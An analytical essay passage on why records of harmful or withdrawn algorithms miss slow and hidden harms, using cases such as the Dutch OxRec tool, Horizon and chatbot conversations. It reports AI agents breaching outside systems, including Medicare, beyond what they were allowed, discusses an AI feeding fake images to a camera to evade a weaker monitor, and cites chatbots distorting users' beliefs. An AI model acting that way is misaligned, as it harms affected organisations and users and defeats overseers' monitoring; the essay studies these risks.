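In 2020 a professor, Gijs van Dijck, warned in an article that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. The service decided that there was no discrimination and took no action. But the inspectorate found that two of OxRec's inputs, a neighborhood score and the person's income, could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. Van Dijck's warning did not cover the software errors, which went unnoticed for years.

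The inspectorate privately warned the service's directors in July 2025, and they began to repair the software. They said that stopping OxRec would badly disrupt their work. But they paused it after the report came out in February 2026, according to a wire story in Welingelichte Kringen, *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. It looks as though the private warning led only to repairs and the directors withdrew the software because of the publicity, though they may also have changed their minds once they had read the full findings.

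*Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated to the day the inspectorate published its findings. If the inspectorate had chosen another agency that year, the monitor would presumably have no entry on the algorithm.

Optimists can fairly claim OxRec as a correction that didn't begin with a victim, a lawsuit or a reporter. But in explaining why it looked, the inspectorate mentions the childcare benefits scandal and a student finance agency whose algorithm discriminated, so harms that were already notorious led it to search for others. A list of visible failures can be useful for prompting such searches even if it is a poor measure of the total.

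### Two American tests

American researchers have found faults in a similar way, by comparing a system's scores with what later happened to patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial risk score that hospitals used to select patients for extra care, using the scores and medical records of about 50,000 patients at one large hospital. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for the program from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

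No patient could have discovered this, because patients the program passed over didn't know their own scores, let alone those of equally sick white patients. The company that made the algorithm confirmed the result on its own data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. The company repaired the score instead of withdrawing it, and Epic did the same with its sepsis model.

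Doctors at one of the hospitals that used Epic's model tested it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked its alerts against the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

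These audits suggest that important faults can go unnoticed in widely used systems, but they probably exaggerate how common such faults are. Auditors look where they expect trouble, and journals and newspapers are more interested in algorithms that fail than in ones that work. This visibility bias affects the Dutch audits less because both bodies also published good results. Three of the court's nine algorithms passed, and the inspectorate found no software errors in the other three tools it examined closely at the probation service. The inspectorate did not declare those three sound, however, since only one of them had ever been tested on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995 to 2002.

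### What the news and the company each recorded

Another way to find out how much the lists miss is to compare them with the records of a company that runs the system. Mengesha and colleagues did this for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, six of them about individual people. The OECD's monitor had 77, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts. Using company figures and the same definition of harm, they estimated that there were about four million harmful conversations that year.

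Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15 percent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. If the same rate held for all chatbots, about 365,000 Americans a week were having such conversations by the end of 2025. The researchers inferred from OpenAI's grades of its models' replies that about 60 percent of replies were bad until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.

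Multiplying these figures gives about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. Most of the four million harmful conversations took place in the first seven months of 2025, when use was growing fast and the replies had not yet improved, a pattern that six news stories couldn't have shown.

The six database entries can't be compared directly with the four million bad replies, because a bad reply is not the same as a suicide attempt, and most bad replies probably did no lasting damage. Nobody knows how often a bad reply contributes to serious harm. If it were one time in 100,000, there would have been 40 serious cases, and the six entries would be 15 percent of them. If it were one in 10,000, there would have been 400 cases, and the entries would be 1.5 percent.

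The estimate of four million may also be too high, because OpenAI graded replies in "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its models may do better in ordinary ones. OpenAI also graded its own models, and by May 2026 Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would be 40,000 harmful conversations and six entries.

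The company can count these conversations whether or not the user realizes that anything went wrong, so its data are much better than news reports for a private harm like this one. But the data depend on the company's willingness to look and to publish. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents it examined.

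### When most victims stay silent

Drug regulators have collected reports of side effects for decades, mostly from doctors, so their experience gives some idea of how much a mature reporting system would catch. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports with the number of cases researchers believed had occurred. In the median study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported. For serious side effects, the median was about 85 percent.

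These figures can't be applied directly to algorithms. A doctor may reasonably not report a well-known side effect. But drugs come with a name on the box, so it is easier to trace a rash to a pill than a lost benefit to a formula. Doctors also have a reporting form and a regulator to send it to, which most people harmed by an algorithm don't.

A regulator can also notice a bad drug when only 6 percent of harms are reported. If a drug harms 50 people and each case has a 6 percent chance of producing a report, independently of the others, the regulator will get at least one report 95 percent of the time. With 1,000 victims it should get about 60. A record that leaves out 94 percent of the harm can therefore still include nearly all the harmful products, provided that each harms many people.

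That supports the reliability claim, since a harmful algorithm often affects thousands of people. In Arkansas, seven plaintiffs out of thousands of victims were enough. But the calculation assumes that each victim has some chance of speaking up, independently of the others. If nobody knows the algorithm exists, or everyone it misjudges is content with the mistake, the chance that anyone speaks up is close to zero, however many victims there are. OxRec produced thousands of wrong categories a year, and it seems nobody reported one.

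### Estimating what two lists both missed

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from two lists, based on how much the lists overlap. Ecologists developed it for counting animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one list has 60 harmful systems, another has 40, and 20 are on both. Half of the second list's cases also appear on the first. If the second list is a fair sample, the first list must contain about half of all cases, which makes the total

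60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two lists contain 80 different systems between them, so about 40 are on neither.

The method assumes that getting onto one list doesn't affect a case's chance of getting onto the other. Lists of AI incidents violate this badly, because they take most of their cases from the news. Suppose 120 harmful systems have been in the news, and each list had a 90 percent chance of including each of the 30 most famous. If the lists still have 60 and 40 entries, they will share about 29, and the estimate falls to 83, only 12 more than the 71 systems already on the lists.

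Other errors make the estimate too high. If one list concentrates on English-language news and the other on everything else, they will overlap less than they would by chance. A researcher may also fail to recognize that two entries describe the same system. The table shows the effect of each problem for invented lists of 60 and 40 entries, assuming the news has covered 120 systems.

| What goes wrong | Systems on both lists | Estimated total |
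| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | 120 |
| Both lists favor the 30 famous cases | 29 | 83 |
| One list has 50 of the 60 English-language cases and the other has 10 | 13 | 180 |
| The researcher misses five of the 20 matches | 15 | 160 |

The estimate in every row includes only systems that have been in the news. If there were 5,000 harmful systems and reporters had covered 120 of them, a perfect calculation would still give 120, because the other 4,880 could not have appeared on either list.

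A third list helps with the first problem. With two lists, a researcher observes three numbers (cases on the first only, on the second only, and on both) and must estimate three unknowns, the total and each list's chance of including a case. The researcher therefore can't use these numbers to test whether the lists are independent. Three lists produce seven such numbers, enough to estimate the total, the coverage of each list, and the link between each pair of lists. The researcher must still assume that the links between pairs capture all the dependence. Adding more lists doesn't help count cases that couldn't have been on any of them.

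The chatbot cases show how little this would achieve. Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in one database and three in the other for 2025. If all three were also in the first database, the estimated total is six. If two were, it is nine, and if only one was, it is 18. They say the two databases probably draw on largely the same sources, so a low estimate is likely. All three estimates are far below the company figures.

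The method works better when institutions other than the press do the recording. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) uses it to study ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 cases a year per 100,000 among those who deployed and 0.38 among those who did not. Adjusted for missing cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44. The lists had thus missed about a quarter of the cases among deployed personnel but about 14 percent among the others, which made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

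An undercount can therefore hide who is hurt as well as how many. The size of the adjustment is uncertain, though. The higher rate corresponds to 53 cases among deployed personnel, but the other methods the paper compares gave between 40 and 45. A total of 40 would mean the lists had missed hardly anyone.

A count of harmful algorithms also treats one that cut care for thousands of people the same as one that annoyed a few dozen. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses the same problem for fatal incidents among migrants. It records which reporting systems picked up each incident and how many people died in it, then estimates both the number of incidents that no system reported and the number of deaths in them. Someone could do the same for algorithms by recording how many people each one affected. In either case, the estimate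 of unrecorded harm comes from the model, because the data contain no incident that every source missed.

### Planting errors

Other fields already use planted faults to measure how much inspectors miss. Software testers have deliberately added bugs to programs, and airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice.

The arithmetic is the same as for capture-recapture, with planted faults taking the place of marked fish. Suppose an agency slips 20 faulty systems into a batch, and the auditors find five of them along with six real faults. They seem to catch a quarter of the faults, so the six they found suggest about 24 real faults in total. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent, which would put the number of real faults between 12 and 69.

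If the auditors caught 18 of the 20 planted faults and found no real ones, weak auditing would be an unlikely explanation for the lack of real ones. But the method depends on the planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones, and people can only plant faults they can imagine. Swapped formulas like those in OxRec would be easy to plant and easy to catch, since a tester could work out a few scores by hand and compare them with the software's. Nobody knows how to plant a realistic example of a chatbot making its users slightly lonelier over a year, so catching most of the planted faults would be little evidence that auditors can find the diffuse harms that matter most to the gradual scenarios. Auditors also shouldn't plant faults in a system that is deciding real people's benefits, so they would have to use copies or invented applicants.

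### What the reporting laws would change

Laws that require reports of AI incidents would strengthen some links in the detection chain, though mostly the later ones.

| Rule | Who has to act | Who learns of it | Link it could strengthen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU reports of serious incidents | Mainly companies that provide high-risk AI systems | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Acting on a known harm |
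| EU monitoring after release | Providers of high-risk systems and of the riskiest general-purpose models | Mainly the provider | Noticing the harm and tracing it |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A handful of leading AI developers | The state | Acting on catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control |
| US securities rules | Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission | The public | Publicizing risks that matter to investors |

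The EU rules are the most relevant to the systems on the withdrawal lists, because their high-risk category includes some uses of AI in employment, education and law enforcement. But the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that came into force on July 27, 2026, delayed the high-risk obligations. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the obligations for such systems now start on December 2, 2027 instead of in August 2026, while those for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules start in August 2028. Reports about benefits or hiring tools are therefore unlikely to arrive in any number before December 2027.

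Older systems may have even longer to comply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments also clarify a grace period. The Dutch inspectorate expects the AI Act to apply to OxRec only from 2030.

The Omnibus makes reports somewhat less scattered. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will receive some serious-incident reports, and that it is now the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. One office could then notice that several companies were having the same problem. But the reports still won't be public, so outside researchers won't be able to count them.

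Richards and colleagues contrast the news stories in AI databases with the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose specialists investigate commercial aviation accidents at length and publish their findings. Other companies can learn from those reports, but a news story about an algorithm seldom contains enough technical detail to help anyone avoid the same mistake.

Companies' securities filings are public, and companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in them. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved, before and after each one. In half the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. The filings covered the types of risk behind 67 percent of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2 percent of those involving damage to things like public information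 or democratic processes. In one of the latter incidents, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, and the filings before and after didn't mention that type of risk.

A company has to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so this is roughly what the rules should produce. Companies must disclose harm done to outsiders when it threatens to cost the company money, which is also when owners are most likely to correct a system voluntarily.

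The EU's monitoring duty is the only rule in the table that could help people notice a harm, because it makes providers collect and analyze data on how their systems perform. Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither the AI Act nor the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how to analyze the data. A provider could collect complaints and see nothing wrong, or it could compare its system's predictions with later outcomes, as the American researchers did with the risk score and the sepsis model. A reporting duty alone would not have helped with OxRec, because for seven years the probation service knew of no incident to report.

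## Whether slow harms surface late or never

OxRec gave wrong scores for seven years before the Dutch inspectorate checked it. Its formulas had been swapped, an error that anyone who looked could find. If most hidden harms are like that, a list of withdrawn algorithms is merely out of date, although people are hurt in the meantime. But some harms may never reach a list. If a thousand offices each make a sensible decision to let software do a little more, people could end up with less say over the results, with no faulty system to withdraw and no one able to show that they had been wronged.

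### Two scandals, halfway through

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Errors in the software made it look as if money was missing. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up the shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 people, many of them for theft or false accounting. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. A High Court judge ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions.

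A researcher who listed harmful systems at the end of 2008, nine years after the first installations, would probably have found nothing about Horizon. In court records, she would have found several hundred people convicted of dishonesty.

The Post Office's Horizon software harmed particular people, bankrupting some and sending some to prison, but tracing the harm to the software took a long time. Many sub-postmasters recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and a sub-postmaster would have needed Fujitsu's records to show this. A list of withdrawn algorithms would still omit Horizon, because the Post Office was running a later version of it in 2025.

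The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also looked small for years. In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of parents who used a particular childminding agency, and a lawyer began to fight their cases. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. Reporters and two members of parliament pursued the story from 2018. The Dutch data protection authority did not report until July 2020 that the tax authority's risk model had unlawfully used people's nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

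A list compiled at the end of 2017 could have included one dispute about 232 families, with no mention of an algorithm. Three years later the count was about 26,000 families. The algorithm was only part of the cause, because officials demanded full repayment for small mistakes whether or not a computer had flagged the claim.

Both harms surfaced late. They can't tell us how many others never surfaced, because we know about these two only because they came out.

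### Cases that haven't arrived yet

Right truncation is the absence from a record of cases that have begun but have not yet come to light. Suppose that half of all harms surface within eight years and that the rate is constant, so that half of the remainder surface in the next eight years, and so on. The chance that a harm has surfaced after *a* years is then

1 − 0.5^(*a*/8)

A harm that began a year ago has an 8 percent chance of having surfaced, and one that began five years ago has a 35 percent chance. If harms began evenly over the last five years, the average chance is about 19 percent. A researcher who finds 19 such cases should then estimate that there are about 100.

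She can make that correction only if she knows how long harms take to surface, and she would underestimate that if she relied on the list. In this example, the 19 cases on it would have taken a year and a half to surface on average, compared with eleven and a half years for all 100, because only the quick ones have had time to surface. Researchers had the same problem with AIDS in the 1980s. They could date the infections of people who had caught the virus from a blood transfusion, but their data included only those who had already fallen ill, so the disease seemed to develop faster than it did.

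Rapid adoption makes the problem worse because a larger share of the harms are recent. If the number of new harms had doubled every year, only about 10 percent of those that began in the last five years would have surfaced.

A young record also can't distinguish harms that surface late from harms that never surface. The table compares two invented possibilities.

| Years since the harm began | Every harm surfaces eventually, half of them within eight years | Half of harms never surface, and half of the others do so within three years |
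| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 35% | 34% |
| 10 | 58% | 45% |
| 20 | 82% | 50% |

For harms begun evenly over the last five years, the average shares are 19 and 20 percent, too close for any list of recent systems to distinguish. Researchers would have to wait a decade or more, or audit a sample of old systems for harms that remain unlisted.

The data on AI incidents are poorly suited to estimating these delays. Jiao and colleagues sensibly marked 2026 as incomplete in their chart of failures by year, but by the same reasoning 2024 and 2025 are incomplete too. Their dataset also has a single date field, which can hold either the year an incident occurred or the year someone reported it publicly, so the delay between the two cannot be calculated from it.

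### Break-ins that the victims missed

Even an event with an exact time can take months to become public. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of past test and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and staff there first read the message the next day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke publicly about the breach on September 24, 97 days after it happened.

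OpenAI found its agent's Medicare breach, which the affected agency had not detected. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

Anthropic had made a similar disclosure on July 30. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests dated back to April. By the time Albanese spoke, Google and Meta had also disclosed that their agents had accessed outside systems, Jose and Thomas write. A list compiled on August 1 would have included Anthropic's three cases and missed the one in Australia.

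Of the 97 days in the Medicare case, 54 passed before OpenAI's team recorded the breach and 43 after. A strict reporting rule could have removed most of the 43 days but none of the 54. OpenAI found the breach because it had kept records of its agents' actions and went back through them. A slow harm may leave no such record, and a company has less reason to search for that kind of harm.

### Harms with no case to find

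*Gradual Disempowerment* and Christiano's essay both describe harm that can grow without anyone making an obvious mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains how this might happen when people hand over important decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable, efficient or reliable. Each handover could be reasonable, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions or change a system's objectives.

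Suppose a country has 50 benefits offices, each with staff who can assess claims by hand. One by one, the offices replace these assessors with software that makes fewer mistakes, and each manager reasonably assumes that other offices will keep people who can do the work. After the last office switches, nobody is left who can, and the country can no longer drop the software if it needs to. An auditor would find that each of the 50 decisions was sound when the manager made it, and every claimant might have received the right amount of money.

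Nothing discovered about a single office would reveal this loss, so it would never appear on a list of harmful or withdrawn systems. But payroll records include the number of assessors, and anyone who added it up across offices could see the total fall to zero. Some harms that can never reach such a list are therefore easy to see in a total, if someone thinks to calculate it.

Other slow harms might also change people's idea of what counts as harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) study conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They suggest these effects compound. Someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in a situation that belief helped create, and over time may drift away from what she values without realizing it.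 She would not complain, and nobody else would complain for her if everyone around her had drifted the same way.

This is the best candidate for a harm that never surfaces, and also the hardest to test. If nobody could ever recognize the change as a loss, anyone who calls it one has to explain why. Sharma and colleagues had some evidence that didn't depend on their own values. A few users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, and one wrote, "it wasn't me." In such cases the harm surfaces late rather than never.

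A sudden incident can also be a sign of a slow harm. Li and colleagues give the example of image generators trained on copyrighted art. The incident is a copyright violation, and the slow harm is that human artists' work may lose its value. A database would include the copyright violation but not the slow harm.

### What correction leaves behind

People can remove only the harms they see, so hidden harms make up a larger share of what remains after each round of correction. Suppose that of 100 harmful systems, 50 do visible harm and 50 do hidden harm. If people withdraw 40 of the visibly harmful ones, 50 of the remaining 60 do hidden harm, and the hidden share rises from 50 to 83 percent.

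The withdrawals in this example still help, because 40 harmful systems are gone and the hidden harm is no worse than before. That changes if owners replace the systems they withdraw. Suppose, pessimistically, that every replacement is harmful and that half of them do visible harm. There are again 100 harmful systems, but the harm is now visible in 30 and hidden in 70. If people again withdraw four-fifths of the systems with visible harm and owners replace them in the same way, the harm will be hidden in 82 of the 100.

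The number of reversals falls from 40 in the first round to 24 in the second and about 14 in the third. Someone who watched only the count might conclude that harmful systems were becoming rare. If only half of the replacements were harmful, correction would reduce the total number of harms from 100 to 72 after two rounds, but hidden harms would still rise from 50 to 64.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a broader argument of this kind in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this also works for advanced AI, people will probably survive, since they can fix the problems they see. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly ones where this process fails, and he wants safety research to concentrate on those.

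Fixing AI problems as they appear could fail in two ways that were already familiar. AI might become very powerful before anyone had time to fix it, or a system might behave well only until it no longer needed to. Wentworth adds simpler ways, such as people failing to notice a problem and so never working on it. He criticizes training AI on human approval for this reason. The training rewards whatever looks good to the rater, so it removes the problems that raters can see and can favor the ones they can't.

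If Wentworth is right, a record of successful reversals covers only cases where the loop worked, so it reveals little about the situations in which the loop fails. But his argument is about where the danger lies, if there is any. It doesn't establish how likely those situations are, so someone could accept every step and still think that the loop will almost always work.

Christiano started from a more hopeful position, but his view that even people who fail to solve alignment would probably prevent overt disasters has a similar implication. In his exchange with Shulman under *What failure looks like*, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought overt failures would be much easier to prevent than subtle ones. For example, before an AI tampered with people's cameras, it would usually show hints of doing so, and a weaker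 AI could recognize these and give it a low reward.

Shulman objected that Christiano himself had described an AI that secretly feeds attractive images to a camera, perhaps with help from an outside attacker. Christiano replied that he had been describing what an AI would do if nobody solved the problem, and he expected people to solve it. He argued that if most futures go well, the realistic failures are the ones that came closest to going well. He conceded that even the protection against overt failures would eventually break down, though quite late.

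His reply implies that the remaining failures would be hard to see partly because people had succeeded in removing the overt ones. It also makes the time available important. Christiano guessed that AI systems might take over within roughly a year once things had gone badly wrong. A harm with an even chance of surfacing within eight years has only about an 8 percent chance of surfacing within one, so in his scenario a harm that surfaces late could be as bad as one that never does.

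There is already some evidence that user feedback would select for harm that users don't mind. Sharma and colleagues found that, when Claude's users rated conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those that the researchers' method had flagged as potentially disempowering to a moderate or severe degree. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. A company that corrected its chatbot only when users were unhappy would not correct the behavior in these conversations, and one that trained it on user ratings might produce more of them.

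### How slow harms do come to light

Optimists can reasonably reply that Horizon and the benefits scandal did surface, even though powerful institutions resisted. In 2009 sub-postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, led by Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after disputing Horizon's figures. A sub-postmaster who thinks she is the only one with a shortfall may suspect her own mistake, but she has reason to suspect the software once she meets dozens of others with the same story. Eventually 555 sub-postmasters sued together. In the Netherlands, the families who first drew attention to the scandal shared a childminding agency and a lawyer. Victims can make a pattern visible this way if they know they have lost something and can find one another.

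Statistics can reveal a harm that its victims can't identify. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients with other patients in London hospitals and found more smokers, and heavier smokers, among those with cancer. No smoker could have learned this from his own illness, since some people who never smoke get lung cancer and most smokers don't. But by then cigarettes had been popular for decades. The comparison also needed people who smoked little or not at all, so the method might be hard to apply to a technology that everyone uses.

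Monitoring by a company can be much faster. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, used a privacy-preserving tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations without waiting for complaints. Severe cases of the most common problem, a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The problems were concentrated in conversations about subjects like relationships and health. In some, the chatbot wrote whole romantic exchanges for users over 50 to 100 messages, including emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

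The problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had given feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. They measured the potential for harm within single conversations, so they could seldom see what users did afterward and couldn't follow anyone for a year. Still, they found a harm that no particular event marked, and the people harmed usually didn't complain and were often satisfied. Such a harm is very hard to notice, even though it leaves a written record.

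*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to expect that people will notice slow harms without any research. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status and influence, while people who choose things that help them flourish will visibly do well. This seems right for a harm like compulsive use of an app, where parents and friends can compare heavy users with other people. The argument is weaker if the harmful use also helps people get ahead. Sharma and colleagues worry about that case, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone but express values that aren't really their own. The visible difference between the two groups would then favor the people who had been disempowered.

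Organizations can also look for signs of trouble before anything fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work found that control systems often degrade over time because people grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, or because their understanding of the system falls out of date. Several weaknesses can build up before an event exposes them together. Audits and reviews of changes to a system can pick up faint signs of these weaknesses, and a lack of such reviews is also a warning sign.

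Leveson warns that concentrating on the triggering event after an accident leaves in place the conditions that allowed the controls to weaken. Withdrawing one algorithm after a scandal can do the same. The Dutch inspectorate did better by treating notorious cases as a reason to examine the probation service.

### Measuring human influence directly

A loss of influence made up of many reasonable decisions would show up only in measurements of influence, if at all. Such measurements barely exist. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists how to quantify disempowerment among its open research questions. In a RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say that there are no widely accepted metrics, and they propose some.

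Moon and Boudreaux draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

For example, suppose a committee of five officials decides by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up only of people. If an AI system takes one seat, four all-human coalitions remain. If AI systems take two seats, only one remains, although people still hold most of the seats. If AI systems take three seats, people can no longer decide anything without an AI system's agreement. Each change might have improved the committee's decisions, and no list of failures would record any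 of them.

People could also lose influence while keeping every seat if an AI system chose which options reached them. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as a separate path, which they call agenda control. It would be harder to detect, because someone would have to know which options the system had left out.

Simpler indicators are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, was set up to gather figures on AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that if organizations make AI easier to deploy without strengthening the limits on its authority, machines will start a rising share of decisions and people will step in less often. Both trends could be good news, since people should step in less often as a tool improves. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*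 makes this objection to many proposed metrics. Everyone using AI to write code, for example, wouldn't mean that programmers had lost control of what they build.

Counting the decisions that a person approved wouldn't settle whether people are in control either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in an active conflict spent as little as 20 seconds approving the output of AI targeting systems, mainly to confirm one demographic detail. A simple count would include all of those approvals. The paper recommends looking at the quality of oversight, including whether reviewers have enough time and can see the underlying data.

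*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests measuring that quality by sending reviewers cases they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. This resembles planting faults for auditors, except that it tests whether the people nominally in charge exercise any judgment. A commenter on the post pointed out that the test would miss failures that come from the institution. A reviewer might spot a bad decision and say nothing for fear of liability, or report it and find that nobody acts for months.

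A single score for a whole society would hide even more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence. It acknowledges that the score doesn't show how influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest. A country where a few executives directed every AI system might score quite well.

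Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. An agency could test this without a theory of influence. Its staff could handle a random tenth of cases without the software for a month, and the agency could then compare their speed and accuracy with the software's. Arkansas, which still had its nurses, would probably have passed in 2016. The 50 benefits offices in the example above would fail, although none had harmed a claimant or had reason to withdraw its software.
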